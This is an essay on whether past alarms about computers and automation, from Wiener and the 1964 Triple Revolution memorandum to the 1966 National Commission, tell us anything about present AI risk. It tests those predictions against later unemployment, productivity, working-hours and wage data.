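# Past alarms about computers and automation as evidence about AI risk

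## The argument from past false alarms

From the 1950s to the 1980s, scientists, economists, officials and journalists warned that computers and automation would end most work, destroy privacy, fail dangerously or escape human control. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat those warnings as evidence about present ones. Many argue that the earlier fears came to nothing and that present fears about AI probably will too. Others find that many of the earlier warnings were correct, were correct but premature, or led people to act in time.

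### The argument in steps

1. People, many of them well informed, feared computers and automation before.
2. What they feared did not happen.
3. Present fears about AI resemble those fears.
4. Present fears about AI therefore deserve a discount: a reader should believe them less than the case made for them would otherwise warrant.

Commentators regularly make this argument. In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), James Pethokoukis (2026) observed that low unemployment and "spiking fears about automation" were again occurring together, and suggested that history might hold a lesson for people with those fears. He had made the argument at more length in *The AI Revolution* (2024). There he wrote that fears of technological unemployment, the lasting joblessness that follows if machines replace workers faster than new work appears,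 had their biggest revival in the 2010s since probably the 1960s. In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, yet by 2024 the unemployment rate was close to its lowest in decades.

Today's alarm only partly resembles that of the 1960s. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) puts American unemployment at 7.1% in May 1961, while the alarm was spreading, and at 3.8% in February 1966, when the alarm was nearly over. *We've Seen This Before… Many Times*, by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (2026), gives 4.1% for October 2026. A slump explains much of the fear of 1961 but cannot explain the present fear, which may still be mistaken for other reasons.

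In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Rikki Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. Her full title adds that technology makes lives better, not worse. That claim differs from premise 2, because a technology can leave most people better off and still do the particular harm that someone warned of.

Thomas Beck, a former chairman of the Federal Labor Relations Authority, gave a fuller version in The Washington Times (2026). He called forecasts that AI would push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years "refuted by history". He cites the Luddites, the weavers who broke textile machines in 1811, the mechanisation of American farms, and a 1964 memo to President Johnson about "cybernation", that decade's word for computer-directed automation. Beck says the pattern should continue because automation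 makes goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and that spending creates work elsewhere. This explanation supports his conclusion better than the list of cases does, because it gives a reason to expect the next case to go like the earlier ones. But it holds only if people can still do the new work better or more cheaply than machines, and Beck grants that AI differs from earlier machines in taking on writing, analysis and design. He allows that "perhaps this time is different", though he doubts it.

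The resemblance in premise 3 is easy to show for jobs. ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank, presented a series of alarms about automation as if they were current, then gave their real dates. They came from a Labor Secretary in 1927, President Kennedy in 1962 and the economist Wassily Leontief in 1983. The argument from false alarms is old too. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless", according to Pessimists Archive, a project on the history of fears about technology. A large automation alarm began three years later, and unemployment was below 4% when it ended. So the argument has a fairly good track record so far, at least on mass unemployment.

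Several writers extend the argument from jobs to human extinction. The management professor Peter Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, complains that experts keep predicting that technology will wipe out first our jobs and then us. His evidence, though, is all about work. He cites the household robots of the 1964 World's Fair, which never arrived, and the truck drivers who were supposed to be obsolete by 2019. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, wrote in an essay for the firm that every important technology has sparked a moral panic. He listed the claim that AI will kill everyone alongside the claim that it will take every job, and attributed both to this kind of panic.

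Marie Boran (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, applies the argument to loss of control, quoting 1940s newspapers that predicted the computer would become "the monster in control". She concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI, which she calls a new development. That weakens premise 3, but it is hard to say by how much. Builders know the machines best, though they also gain when the machines sound powerful. Cappelli blames much of the past hype on developers and vendors who talked up their own tools.

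### The opposite argument

The same decades also support the opposite argument. The old warnings were often right, right but early, or heeded in time to prevent the harm. Present warnings resemble the old ones, so they deserve more attention than they get.

A history of the automation debate, published in the magazine The American Interest, concludes that people who warned about automation in the 1950s and 1960s badly overestimated the speed of change but were partly right about its direction. Manufacturing output rose briskly while factory jobs shrank as a share of employment. After the recession of 1973–74, workers in middle-paid jobs began to lose ground to those above and below them. Americans had argued intensely about automation while it did little damage, but the public debate had largely stopped by the time it did more. The article also notes that some economists attribute most of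 the lost factory jobs to trade and outsourcing, in which case the early warnings deserve less credit.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) draws on a much shorter record of about ten years. He argues that in that time the people who sounded alarmist about AI forecast its progress well, while those who sounded reasonable forecast it badly. He cites the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. The successes Bregman describes are mostly forecasts of what AI would be able to do and how many people would use it. Someone can get those forecasts right and still be wrong about the harm that follows, so his record supports the alarmists' views on how fast AI would progress more than their predictions of catastrophe.

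### Four alarms, 1950 to 1986

The warnings came in four waves, with some overlap.

- Around 1950. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that automatic machines would bring unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. UNIVAC I, which the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I* calls the first successful civilian computer, went to the Bureau only in 1951, so this alarm preceded the machines it was about.
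- 1958 to 1966. Unemployment stayed high after the recession of 1958, and many people blamed automation. Kennedy asked Congress in 1961 for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers. In 1964 a group of 35 intellectuals and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, told Johnson that cybernation was breaking the link between work and income. A national commission rejected the idea of an imminent economic transformation in February 1966, and the debate soon died away.
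- 1965 to 1974. The fear in these years was of data banks, large computer files on private citizens. It began with a proposal for a national data centre that would pool the records of federal agencies, and it led to the Privacy Act of 1974. Around 1971 Time magazine reported that computers kept track of almost every bank cheque and scrutinised every federal income tax return.
- 1978 to 1986. Cheap microchips revived the fear for jobs, this time in Britain as much as in America. The British prime minister James Callaghan asked a think tank to study what the new technology would do to employment, and *The New York Times* ran an article under the headline "A Robot is After Your Job".

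Computers were rare during the first two of these waves. Clemson University's *College and University Computers in the Southeast US, 1955-1961* puts the number in use in the United States at 240 in 1955 and 7,550 in 1961. *There are Forty Computers on American University Campuses*, citing a 1967 book, gives a total of only 40 at universities in 1957. The American Interest gives about 16,000 nationwide by the mid-1960s, which is probably low for 1965. Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) lists 13,718 American-made machines installed by January 1963 and another 9,008 on order, although it sorts them by maker, not country, and includes some simple card calculators. On either figure, most workplaces had no computer.

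The machines were also very weak. ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, weighed 30 tons and at first could store only twenty ten-digit numbers. The IBM 650, a common choice for universities in the late 1950s, cost about $182,000, or roughly $1.8 million in 2023 money. A 1960s performance index rated it at about 111 scientific operations a second.

Both sides can use these numbers. Someone who doubts the present alarm can point out that clever people once predicted the end of work from a few thousand feeble machines, and may be extrapolating just as freely today. Someone who shares the alarm can answer that the old warnings failed because the machines were feeble, so that failure is little evidence about what far stronger ones will do. The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, says people usually give him this second answer when he brings up the 1960s. He replies that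 the important question is how an economy and its workforce adjust to a new technology, not how technologies differ, and that they have adjusted many times. He adds that when people claim the present is unique, the claim often looks weaker a decade later.

Taylor's reply is a good one about jobs, where earlier fears proved wrong because employers and workers adjusted. It does not carry over to the fear that machines will escape control. That fear is mostly about how powerful the machines are, and there is no labour market to absorb the shock.

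### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters compare with a new case to estimate its probability. The base rate is the share of those past cases in which the outcome occurred. If 40 out of 50 past warnings failed, the base rate of failure is 80%, and a person who knew nothing else about the fifty-first warning would start from that figure. Estimating from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself, such as what an AI system can do, how its makers trained it, and who could stop it. Pethokoukis and Schlott take the outside view, while an engineer who has watched a system misbehave in tests and worries about its successors takes the inside view.

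The outside view depends on which past cases are chosen for comparison. Beck's class contains two centuries of machines that threatened jobs. Boran's contains genetically modified food, self-replicating nanomachines and "bicycle face", an affliction that Victorians expected women cyclists to develop. Diamandis ranks periods of technological disruption in American history by his own scores out of 40 and places AI seventh, with 28 points, two fewer than computers and industrial robots. His class contains upheavals that really took place, so he concludes that the country has survived worse, which is a different claim from saying that the alarms were false.

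Selection is another problem. Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive for his claim that moral panics follow a pattern. A collection like this can show that false alarms are common. But to the extent that it favours fears that now look foolish, it cannot show what share of all warnings were false, because it leaves out the ones that came true.

### Five verdicts on an old warning

Premise 2 treats every past warning as either right or wrong. Five verdicts fit the cases better.

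- Held up: the harm occurred, in roughly the form and at roughly the time the warning gave.
- Failed: the harm did not occur, and nobody's action on the warning explains its absence. This is a false alarm in the strict sense.
- Early: the direction was right and the date was wrong.
- Averted: the harm did not occur because people acted on the warning.
- Undecided: the evidence is too thin, or the conditions that the warning assumed have not yet arisen.

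Only the second verdict clearly supports the argument's conclusion that new warnings should be discounted. A warning that came early is evidence that its author understood what was coming, even though the dates were wrong. An averted harm is a reason to take the next warning seriously, although the original warning looks like a false alarm to anyone who doesn't examine the case closely.

Two of the verdicts are easy to abuse. Without a time limit, a defender can call any failed prediction "early", so that verdict should require that the harm has since arrived in the form described. "Averted" should require evidence that the action taken reduced the danger described in the warning. For example, politicians responded to the automation alarm of the early 1960s, and unemployment fell. But the 1966 commission blamed the earlier joblessness on weak demand for goods and services, not on faster technological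 change, and credited government spending and tax policy with the recovery. If the commission was right, the government solved a different problem from the one the alarmists had identified.

### Five kinds of AI risk claim

An AI risk claim is a claim that AI will cause a stated harm. The harm has to be named each time because a record of past alarms can be strong evidence about one kind of harm and almost no evidence about another.

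The argument from past false alarms is strongest for job loss, which has by far the richest record. That record includes official statistics, several alarms whose outcomes are known, and a known mechanism by which economies have recovered.

Misuse means that people deliberately do harm with AI. The most similar past warnings were that governments and companies would abuse computer files and that intruders would break into computers. Accidents are unintended harms from faulty systems or from systems used in the wrong setting, and many inquiries and reports have documented computing accidents. Both kinds of harm occur as many separate incidents of varying severity. Past cases can therefore give some idea of how often these harms happen and how bad they get, which is more useful than knowing only whether a warning came true.

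Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Alan Turing discussed the possibility on BBC radio at the start of the period. He was talking about machines that could outthink people, and no such machine existed for decades. The fact that the computers of 1965 stayed under control is therefore weak evidence about machines that can outthink people.

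Human extinction is the hardest risk to judge from any historical record. Boran, after quoting Turing, remarks that "We're still here." Anyone looking back on past warnings of extinction would have to say the same, whether or not the warnings were sound, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true. Older cases can provide only indirect evidence, about the steps that might lead to extinction, such as misuse or loss of control, and about how well the people who gave the gravest warnings judged the smaller dangers of their time.

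## What was predicted about jobs, and who disagreed

In 1950 Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to slaves. He argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's terms, so workers would be unable to earn a living from tasks that a self-correcting machine can do. He therefore warned of unemployment that would make even the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (quoted in The American Interest), and he expected it to affect office workers as well as manual workers. He estimated that the new machines would become established in ten to twenty years, between 1960 and 1970, or sooner if there was a war.

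The slavery argument applies to any task that a machine does more cheaply than a person, but it doesn't show that such tasks will ever make up most of the economy. Wiener had only a handful of working examples, such as steel rolling and canning. In *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962), the pamphlet that introduced the word "cybernation", the social psychologist Donald Michael tried to show that automation would spread much more widely. Optimists expected shops, offices and other services to hire the people whom factories let go. Michael, looking about twenty years ahead, expected computers to take over work there too, along with much of middle management.

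### The Triple Revolution

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the most famous prediction of the period to President Johnson on 22 March 1964. It named three revolutions, in cybernation, weapons and human rights, and wrote mostly about the first. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin.

The Committee's argument had more steps than Wiener's. It argued that people in an industrial economy get their buying power mainly from wages, but computer-run machinery can produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. Displaced workers fall back on small welfare payments and buy less, which costs other workers their jobs. The Committee therefore claimed that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken". It wanted the government to guarantee every individual and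 family an adequate income as a right.

It offered three main pieces of evidence:

- Output per man-hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, above the historical average, and the Committee expected it to rise faster still "from now on".
- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s. The Committee thought the true number of people who wanted work was over 8 million, twice the official count, because many had stopped looking.
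- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had produced only about 200,000 by its own efforts. The Committee said that if computers spread through the service industries, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

The first point is weak. Three years is a short period, and these years followed a recession, when firms can usually raise output faster than they hire. The point about people who had given up looking for work is stronger, because the unemployment rate leaves them out.

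The Committee gave no deadline, but it plainly meant soon, since it said its concerns were not fanciful matters for a society three or four generations away. Its forecast also depended somewhat on military and space spending, which absorbed about 10% of national output. Without that spending, the Committee said, unemployment would be several times higher. It expected this support for jobs to weaken, but the Vietnam War soon strengthened it. That gives the Committee's defenders a partial excuse for what followed, though the Committee had expected joblessness to grow in any case.

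Most signatories backed a transitional programme of public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, training for 100,000 more teachers a year, and government licensing to control the pace of cybernation. Two others, the consulting economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, thought this programme suited the old economy of scarcity, because machines would fill any new conventional jobs too. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) insisted that the change was "something completely new" rather than a continuation of the previous 150 years of industrial organisation.

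### Abundance and leisure

Many of the same people expected the machines to make everyone rich. In *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961), Theobald asked how Americans would cope if, by 2000, their standard of living tripled or quadrupled and their working hours fell by the same factor. The sociologist David Riesman worried about what people would do all day, and proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help them. According to Daniel Akst's *Automation Anxiety*, Riesman also thought the middle class had already lost "the zest for possessions". The leisure forecast depended on something like that premise, because a society that can produce more per hour may take the gain as free time or as goods, and it takes mostly free time only if people have had enough goods.

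Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and his co-author Anthony Wiener quantified the idea in *The Year 2000* (1967). According to The American Interest, in their main scenario lower-middle-class Americans would earn between $82,000 and $164,000 in 2000, adjusted for inflation, while working two-thirds of the hours they worked in 1965. The book also outlined nine versions of a four-day week. Akst adds that Kahn predicted 13 weeks of holiday.

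These forecasters were extending a real decline in working hours, but the decline was already slowing. According to figures the 1966 Commission published, the average American worked 2,662 hours in 1909, 2,037 in 1957 and 1,999 in 1964. From 1957 to 1964, hours fell at about half the earlier rate.

Economists also disagreed about whether people would keep finding things to buy as they grew richer. Herbert Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, projected the same growth rate a century on, to $224,000, and said that people would surely reach a limit to what they could want. If they did, demand would stop growing while productivity kept rising, and jobs would disappear. Simon replied that he trusted people to think of reasonable ways to spend the money. In *The Automation Bogy*,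 published in *Dissent*, he named Heilbroner and Michael among the "criers of alarm".

Simon had forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He did not think mass unemployment would follow, because what a machine can do and what employers will pay people to do are separate questions. Readers who treat the two as one forecast will misjudge both Simon and his opponents.

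### Weak demand or automation

In the early 1960s, economists and officials argued about why unemployment stayed high. The expansionists blamed weak demand, meaning that households, firms and government were not buying enough to keep everyone employed. The structuralists blamed automation, which they thought had left many people without the skills employers wanted.

Ben Seligman, research director of a retail clerks' union and another signatory of the memorandum, argued the structuralist case in Commentary. He calculated that if output per worker rose by 3.6% a year, an economy with 60 million private workers would have to create 2.1 million jobs a year to keep employment steady, plus 1.5 million for young people starting work. A tax cut would raise spending, but he doubted that much of it would help displaced miners or packinghouse workers. Their old industries could meet extra orders with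 fewer people, and new jobs required skills they lacked. Only about 27,500 unemployed people received federal training in 1963, while Congress hoped for 400,000 within three years.

The President's Council of Economic Advisers took the expansionist side, telling the Senate that a free labour market had proven it could match workers to jobs once demand was strong enough. The sociologist Daniel Bell agreed. In an August 1965 review of the automation literature in The New York Review of Books, he called the case for a cybernation revolution speculative. He cited a finding in Fortune magazine that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process.

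Leon Keyserling, who had chaired President Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote to The New York Review of Books in support of Bell, but expected productivity to keep rising at the high recent rates or faster. In a passage of the letter reproduced in *Quote of day from Leon Keyserling* (2012), he called structural unemployment a grossly exaggerated problem, but said the country would need large changes in what it spent money on. So a well-informed economist could accept the Triple Revolution's forecast for productivity and reject its forecast for jobs.

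John Diebold, the consultant who gave "automation" its modern meaning, took a position between the two camps. He defined automation as redesigning a factory's processes, machines and sometimes its products together. That takes longer than installing a new machine, and he rejected the idea that computers would spread quickly through the economy. He accepted that automation would cost some people their jobs, saw education as the remedy, and complained that the critics argued from anecdotes because nobody had collected the facts. He was less careful when he predicted that videophones would be common by 1969.

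Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, welcomed automation at first because he expected it to remove the dirtiest and dullest work. In wage talks he pressed for a guaranteed annual wage, which would reduce what employers gained by replacing workers with machines. As factory jobs kept disappearing, he moved towards the structuralists and asked for job training and aid for towns hurt by the losses.

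Expansionists and structuralists agreed that when output per worker rises, total output has to rise too or jobs will be lost. They disagreed about whether the government could raise demand fast enough, and whether the extra demand would reach the people whom machines had displaced. Congress cut taxes early in 1964, which tested both questions.

### The 1966 Commission

Congress also asked for an inquiry. In July 1963, senators introduced a resolution for a presidential commission on automation. By the July 1964 hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), a subcommittee had heard some 26 witnesses. Johnson signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August, and the commission published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

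The commission had fourteen members. The only economists were Howard Bowen, the chairman, and Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes were union leaders. The other members included Bell, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, and industrialists such as Edwin Land of Polaroid and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

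The law limited the Commission to the next ten years, so its findings are evidence about 1966 to 1976. The Commission did not try to predict how machines might affect work in the long run.

The Commission found no direct way to measure technological progress, so it used output per man-hour. Education and equipment also affect that figure, but the members reasoned that any change large enough to transform the economy would have to show up in it. Output per man-hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the later rate was only 2.5%. Growth had sped up significantly, but without a sudden break. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2% growth and in about 24 years at 3%.

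In 1965, a correspondent of The New York Review of Books complained that Bell gave the measure too much authority, and quoted Solomon Fabricant, a pioneer of productivity statistics, as saying that economists had not yet solved the measurement problem.

The Commission also drew on studies of how long inventions take to spread. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years before 1920 to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield looked at 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear acceleration. Both samples are small. But even 14 years is longer than the Commission's ten-year horizon, so the Commission concluded that most of the technologies that would matter by 1976 were probably already in commercial development and could be identified.

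A 1964 Labor Department survey covered the 36 largest American industries. According to Bell, the department saw no likelihood of "computerization" in 16 of them during the coming decade. Later accounts often credit the survey to the Commission and say the 16 industries had no prospect of automation. The finding Bell reported was narrower, because other kinds of labour-saving machinery could still arrive. A June 1964 newspaper report on the department's industry forecasts was headlined *Gloomy Reading on Automation*, so readers could find the department's work either alarming or reassuring.

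The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966), extended the survey to 40 industries. It expected employment by 1970 to rise in 17 of them, which employed 77% of the workers covered, and to fall in 13. For the rest, it expected little change or was uncertain. Its counts of machines in use are more informative than its forecasts. By early 1965, process industries such as oil refining and papermaking had about 400 computers helping to run their plants, and fewer than a dozen systems anywhere set the controls without a human operator. About 7,000 of the country's roughly 2 million machine tools ran on coded instructions. Heavy job losses had come mostly from older kinds of change. Coal mining lost 41% of its jobs between 1957 and 1964, and the railways lost about a third.

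The Commission considered the view that a glut of productivity was about to make employment obsolete and replied, "We dissent from this view." Its reasoning began with the fact that unemployment holds steady when output grows as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, minus any fall in hours worked. The Commission expected output per hour across the whole economy to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3% or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising.

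Between 1953 and 1960, output grew by only 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. After 1960, output grew by just over 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. By Seligman's own figures, output per hour rose faster in the early 1960s than in the 1950s, so unemployment should have risen if rapid automation had been the main cause of high unemployment. The Commission blamed high unemployment on "passive public policy" instead.

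Unemployment figures for 1965 may also count against Seligman's claim that new demand would not help unskilled workers. Unemployment fell most among the least educated that year. It dropped from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. This support for the expansionists has limits, because war spending was rising at the same time and the rates leave out people who had given up looking for work. Still, on the dispute as the two sides had framed it, the evidence clearly favored the expansionists.

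The Commission still proposed public jobs and an income floor. It pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers most prefer at the front. Employers hire from further back as demand rises, and education and training can move a person forward. But if the government relies only on raising demand, prices start to climb before employers reach the end of the queue. So the Commission also wanted to create jobs for the people at the back, through a five-year programme of public service work in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It suggested starting with about $2 billion, enough for some 500,000 full-time posts.

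The commission asked Congress to study a "negative income tax" for people who could not work, including the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner. Under this scheme, the Treasury would pay money to households below a set income. The commission's members said their concern was for economic progress, not "fear of technological change", and they thought a productive country could afford an income floor. The Triple Revolution called for a more generous version because its signatories thought jobs were ending, which the commission did not expect.

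The Commission's members agreed less than they appeared to. Reuther, Beirne, Hayes and two others complained that the report lacked urgency. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, both from industry, thought it gave technology too little credit. When Johnson asked the members what working hours should be, they could not agree on a useful answer.

### Horses and microchips

The sharpest criticism came in December 1966, when a reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused the Commission of avoiding the term "technological unemployment". This was not quite fair, since the Commission did use the term, though only in a passing remark about earlier public debates. The reviewer made a better argument by comparing workers to horses. America had some 20 million horses in 1910, all fully employed, eating better and working shorter hours than before. A commission studying their prospects in 1907 would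 have projected more of the same. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them. Output per horse on farms rose sharply as the number of horses fell, and the reviewer argued that no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs.

The reviewer's comparison with horses is an objection to the Commission's method more than to its ten-year forecast. The Commission had good evidence that extra demand still created work for people in 1966, but it had extended past trends, and the trends for horses had once looked healthy too. The reviewer did not predict that people would share the horses' fate, because people can vote and the reviewer thought a democracy would never allow it. The lasting question, in the reviewer's view, was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

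The economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison between workers and horses in 1983, when he said that people's role in production would shrink as the role of horses did after tractors arrived. He set no date, and his prediction depends on machines becoming better and cheaper than people at most kinds of work. No one can say it has failed until that happens.

Other writers in the late 1970s made riskier predictions, with figures and dates. Simon Nora and Alain Minc, reporting to the French president in 1978, thought computers could cut staff in banking and insurance by about 30% over ten years. The British trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, in *The Collapse of Work* (1979), predicted about 5 million unemployed in Britain by the end of the century if the country adopted the new technology. They expected somewhat higher unemployment if it refused, because foreign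 competitors would take its markets.

### Four claims to test

Much of this writing is too vague to check against statistics, but four claims are specific enough. They are separate claims, since several of these writers accepted one and rejected another.

1. **Mass unemployment.** Wiener expected worse than the 1930s by about 1970. The Triple Revolution's signatories expected a permanent jobless class and almost no new private jobs. Jenkins and Sherman expected 5 million unemployed in Britain by 2000. A fair test has to look at the share of adults in work as well as the unemployment rate, because the signatories said that the official rate hid people who had given up.
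2. **Ever faster productivity growth.** This is the cleanest disagreement. The signatories expected output per man-hour to grow faster than the 3.5% a year of the early 1960s. The Commission expected no substantial change in the next decade from the postwar trend, which was 3.2% in the private economy.
3. **Abundant leisure.** Two-thirds of the hours of the mid-1960s would be a working year of about 1,330 hours in 2000, and Theobald's question implied far fewer. If hours had merely gone on falling by 0.3% or 0.4% a year, as the Commission described the long-run trend, the figure would be between about 1,730 and 1,790.
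4. **Harm concentrated on less-skilled workers.** Almost everyone accepted some form of this. Bell, who in 1956 had called visions of a jobless population "silly", wrote in the same book that many older workers might never again find suitable jobs and that some districts would decay as their industries left. The Commission warned that if non-white workers kept only their existing share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national one. Wiener and Heilbroner were the main dissenters, because they expected machines to take clerical work too. The test is how jobs and pay changed for people with different levels of schooling, and for clerks and machine operators in the middle, over several decades and not only the ten years that the Commission considered.

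## What employment, wage and productivity figures show

### Unemployment

American unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in 1961. It was back to about 5.0% by August 1964, according to Conversable Economist, and reached 3.4% before the decade ended. Wiener had expected something worse than the 1930s by about 1970, and it did not happen. Jenkins and Sherman were also too pessimistic in expecting about 5 million unemployed in Britain in 2000. The number passed 3 million in the 1980s but was below 2 million in 2000.

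Unemployment fell below its pre-recession level while firms were installing computers faster than ever, which supports the Commission's view that weak demand had caused most of the unemployment of 1961. But almost everything people bought then took human labour to produce. Higher spending might not reduce unemployment again in an economy where that is no longer true.

The economist David Autor notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that the share of Americans in paid work rose during the twentieth century, even as women moved from the home into the job market, and that unemployment has no long-run upward trend. The forecast in The Triple Revolution therefore fails over the long run, despite its objection that the official unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Women's entry into the job market could hide job losses among men, but it is hard to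 reconcile with an economy that was running out of work.

The objection still matters for reading current figures. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. One economist he quotes took the report as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire. But the rate would also fall if discouraged workers stopped looking for jobs.

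### Productivity

The signatories expected output per hour to grow faster than the 3.5% a year of the early 1960s. American productivity growth instead roughly halved after 1973 and stayed low for about two decades. It picked up for about ten years from the mid-1990s, then slowed again. The 1966 Commission had expected the postwar trend to continue for ten years. It was wrong about the last three, though by much less than the signatories were.

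The signatories argued that jobs would vanish if machines raised output per hour ever faster. Output per hour did not grow ever faster after 1973, so the decades since then have not tested their argument, and the failure of their unemployment forecast is less reassuring than it looks. The early 1960s are a better test, because productivity was growing quickly and unemployment fell anyway, but that period lasted only a few years.

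### Leisure

Kahn and Wiener's main scenario implied a working year of about 1,330 hours in 2000. In November 2026, the average job on a private American payroll took 34.4 hours a week, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), or about 1,790 hours over 52 paid weeks. That is about a third more than the forecast. The comparison is rough because payroll figures count jobs, not people. Someone with two part-time jobs is counted as two jobs with short hours, so average hours per worker are probably a little higher.

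On these figures, hours fell by only about 0.2% a year after 1964, slower than the long-run trend the Commission had described.

Machines made it possible for people to work far less. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Average earnings in 1915 were $633, or $14,711 in 2015 money, and the average private-sector job in 2015 paid $858 a week. Few people chose to work so little, and few employers would have let them. Autor adds that people spend much of their free time on consumption such as travel, shopping and eating out, so more leisure can increase what they want to buy. So far, Simon has been right and Heilbroner wrong about whether people would run out of things to want.

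### Who lost ground

The fourth claim, that the harm would fall on less-skilled workers, has been the most accurate, although many of the jobs that disappeared were in the middle of the pay scale.

Autor's explanation is that a conventional computer can do a task only after a programmer has spelled out every step. Bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly can be spelled out in this way. Autor calls such tasks "routine", and they are common in middle-paid jobs. Two other kinds of work were harder to program. Managers and professionals solve problems and persuade people, while cleaners, cooks and care workers do things that almost anyone can do but nobody can fully describe, such as moving safely around a cluttered room. Computers therefore removed work from the middle of the pay scale while the two ends grew, a pattern economists call labour-market polarisation.

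Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. Autor also cites figures for 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010. Middle-paid jobs lost share in all of them, from 4.9 percentage points in Portugal to 14.9 in Ireland. The countries differed in their unions, tax systems and trade, so a common cause such as technology probably played some part.

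Clerical and sales jobs grew as a share of American employment between 1940 and 1980, while farm work and labouring shrank. The clerical and sales share began to fall only after about 1980. Wiener was right that machines would reach the office, but he expected it at least ten years too early. Michael, looking about twenty years ahead in 1962, was much closer on the date, but the mass unemployment he feared did not follow.

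Wages in low-paid jobs rose in the 1990s, when employers were short of workers. They generally fell after 2000, even though low-paid service jobs were growing faster than any others. Autor suspects that people who could no longer find middle-paid work moved into these jobs, which require little training, and held wages down. If he is right, automation hurt the least educated workers partly by increasing competition for their jobs.

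Economists disagree about how much of the change in wages automation explains. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over, based on how many of its members did routine jobs in industries that were automating quickly. Groups that lost more tasks had worse wage growth. They concluded that this loss of tasks accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

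The World Economic Forum (2020) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's objection to an older theory that technology mainly makes skilled workers more productive. If that theory were right, productivity should have grown by about 2% a year since 1963 and low-skilled workers' wages by about 1%. Productivity actually grew by about 1.2% a year, and low-skilled workers' real wages have fallen since the 1970s. Automation that replaces workers while saving firms only a little money would fit both facts. These productivity figures probably allow for capital as well as labour, so they aren't comparable with the Triple Revolution's 3.5%.

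Bivens and Zipperer (2024), researchers at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that wage growth has been weak because deliberate policy decisions gave employers more power over ordinary workers, and that technology had little to do with it. They point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, give the same explanation for the widening gap between productivity and the median worker's hourly pay.

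Timing is the best evidence critics have against the view that automation held wages down. The Economic Policy Institute notes that typical wages kept pace with productivity for 30 years after the Second World War. Automation was also rapid in those decades, so it cannot be enough on its own to hold wages down. A defender of the automation account can reply that the earlier machines replaced farmhands and labourers while offices were hiring, whereas the later ones replaced office staff. That is plausible, but it implies that the effect of automation depends on what else is happening in the labour market.

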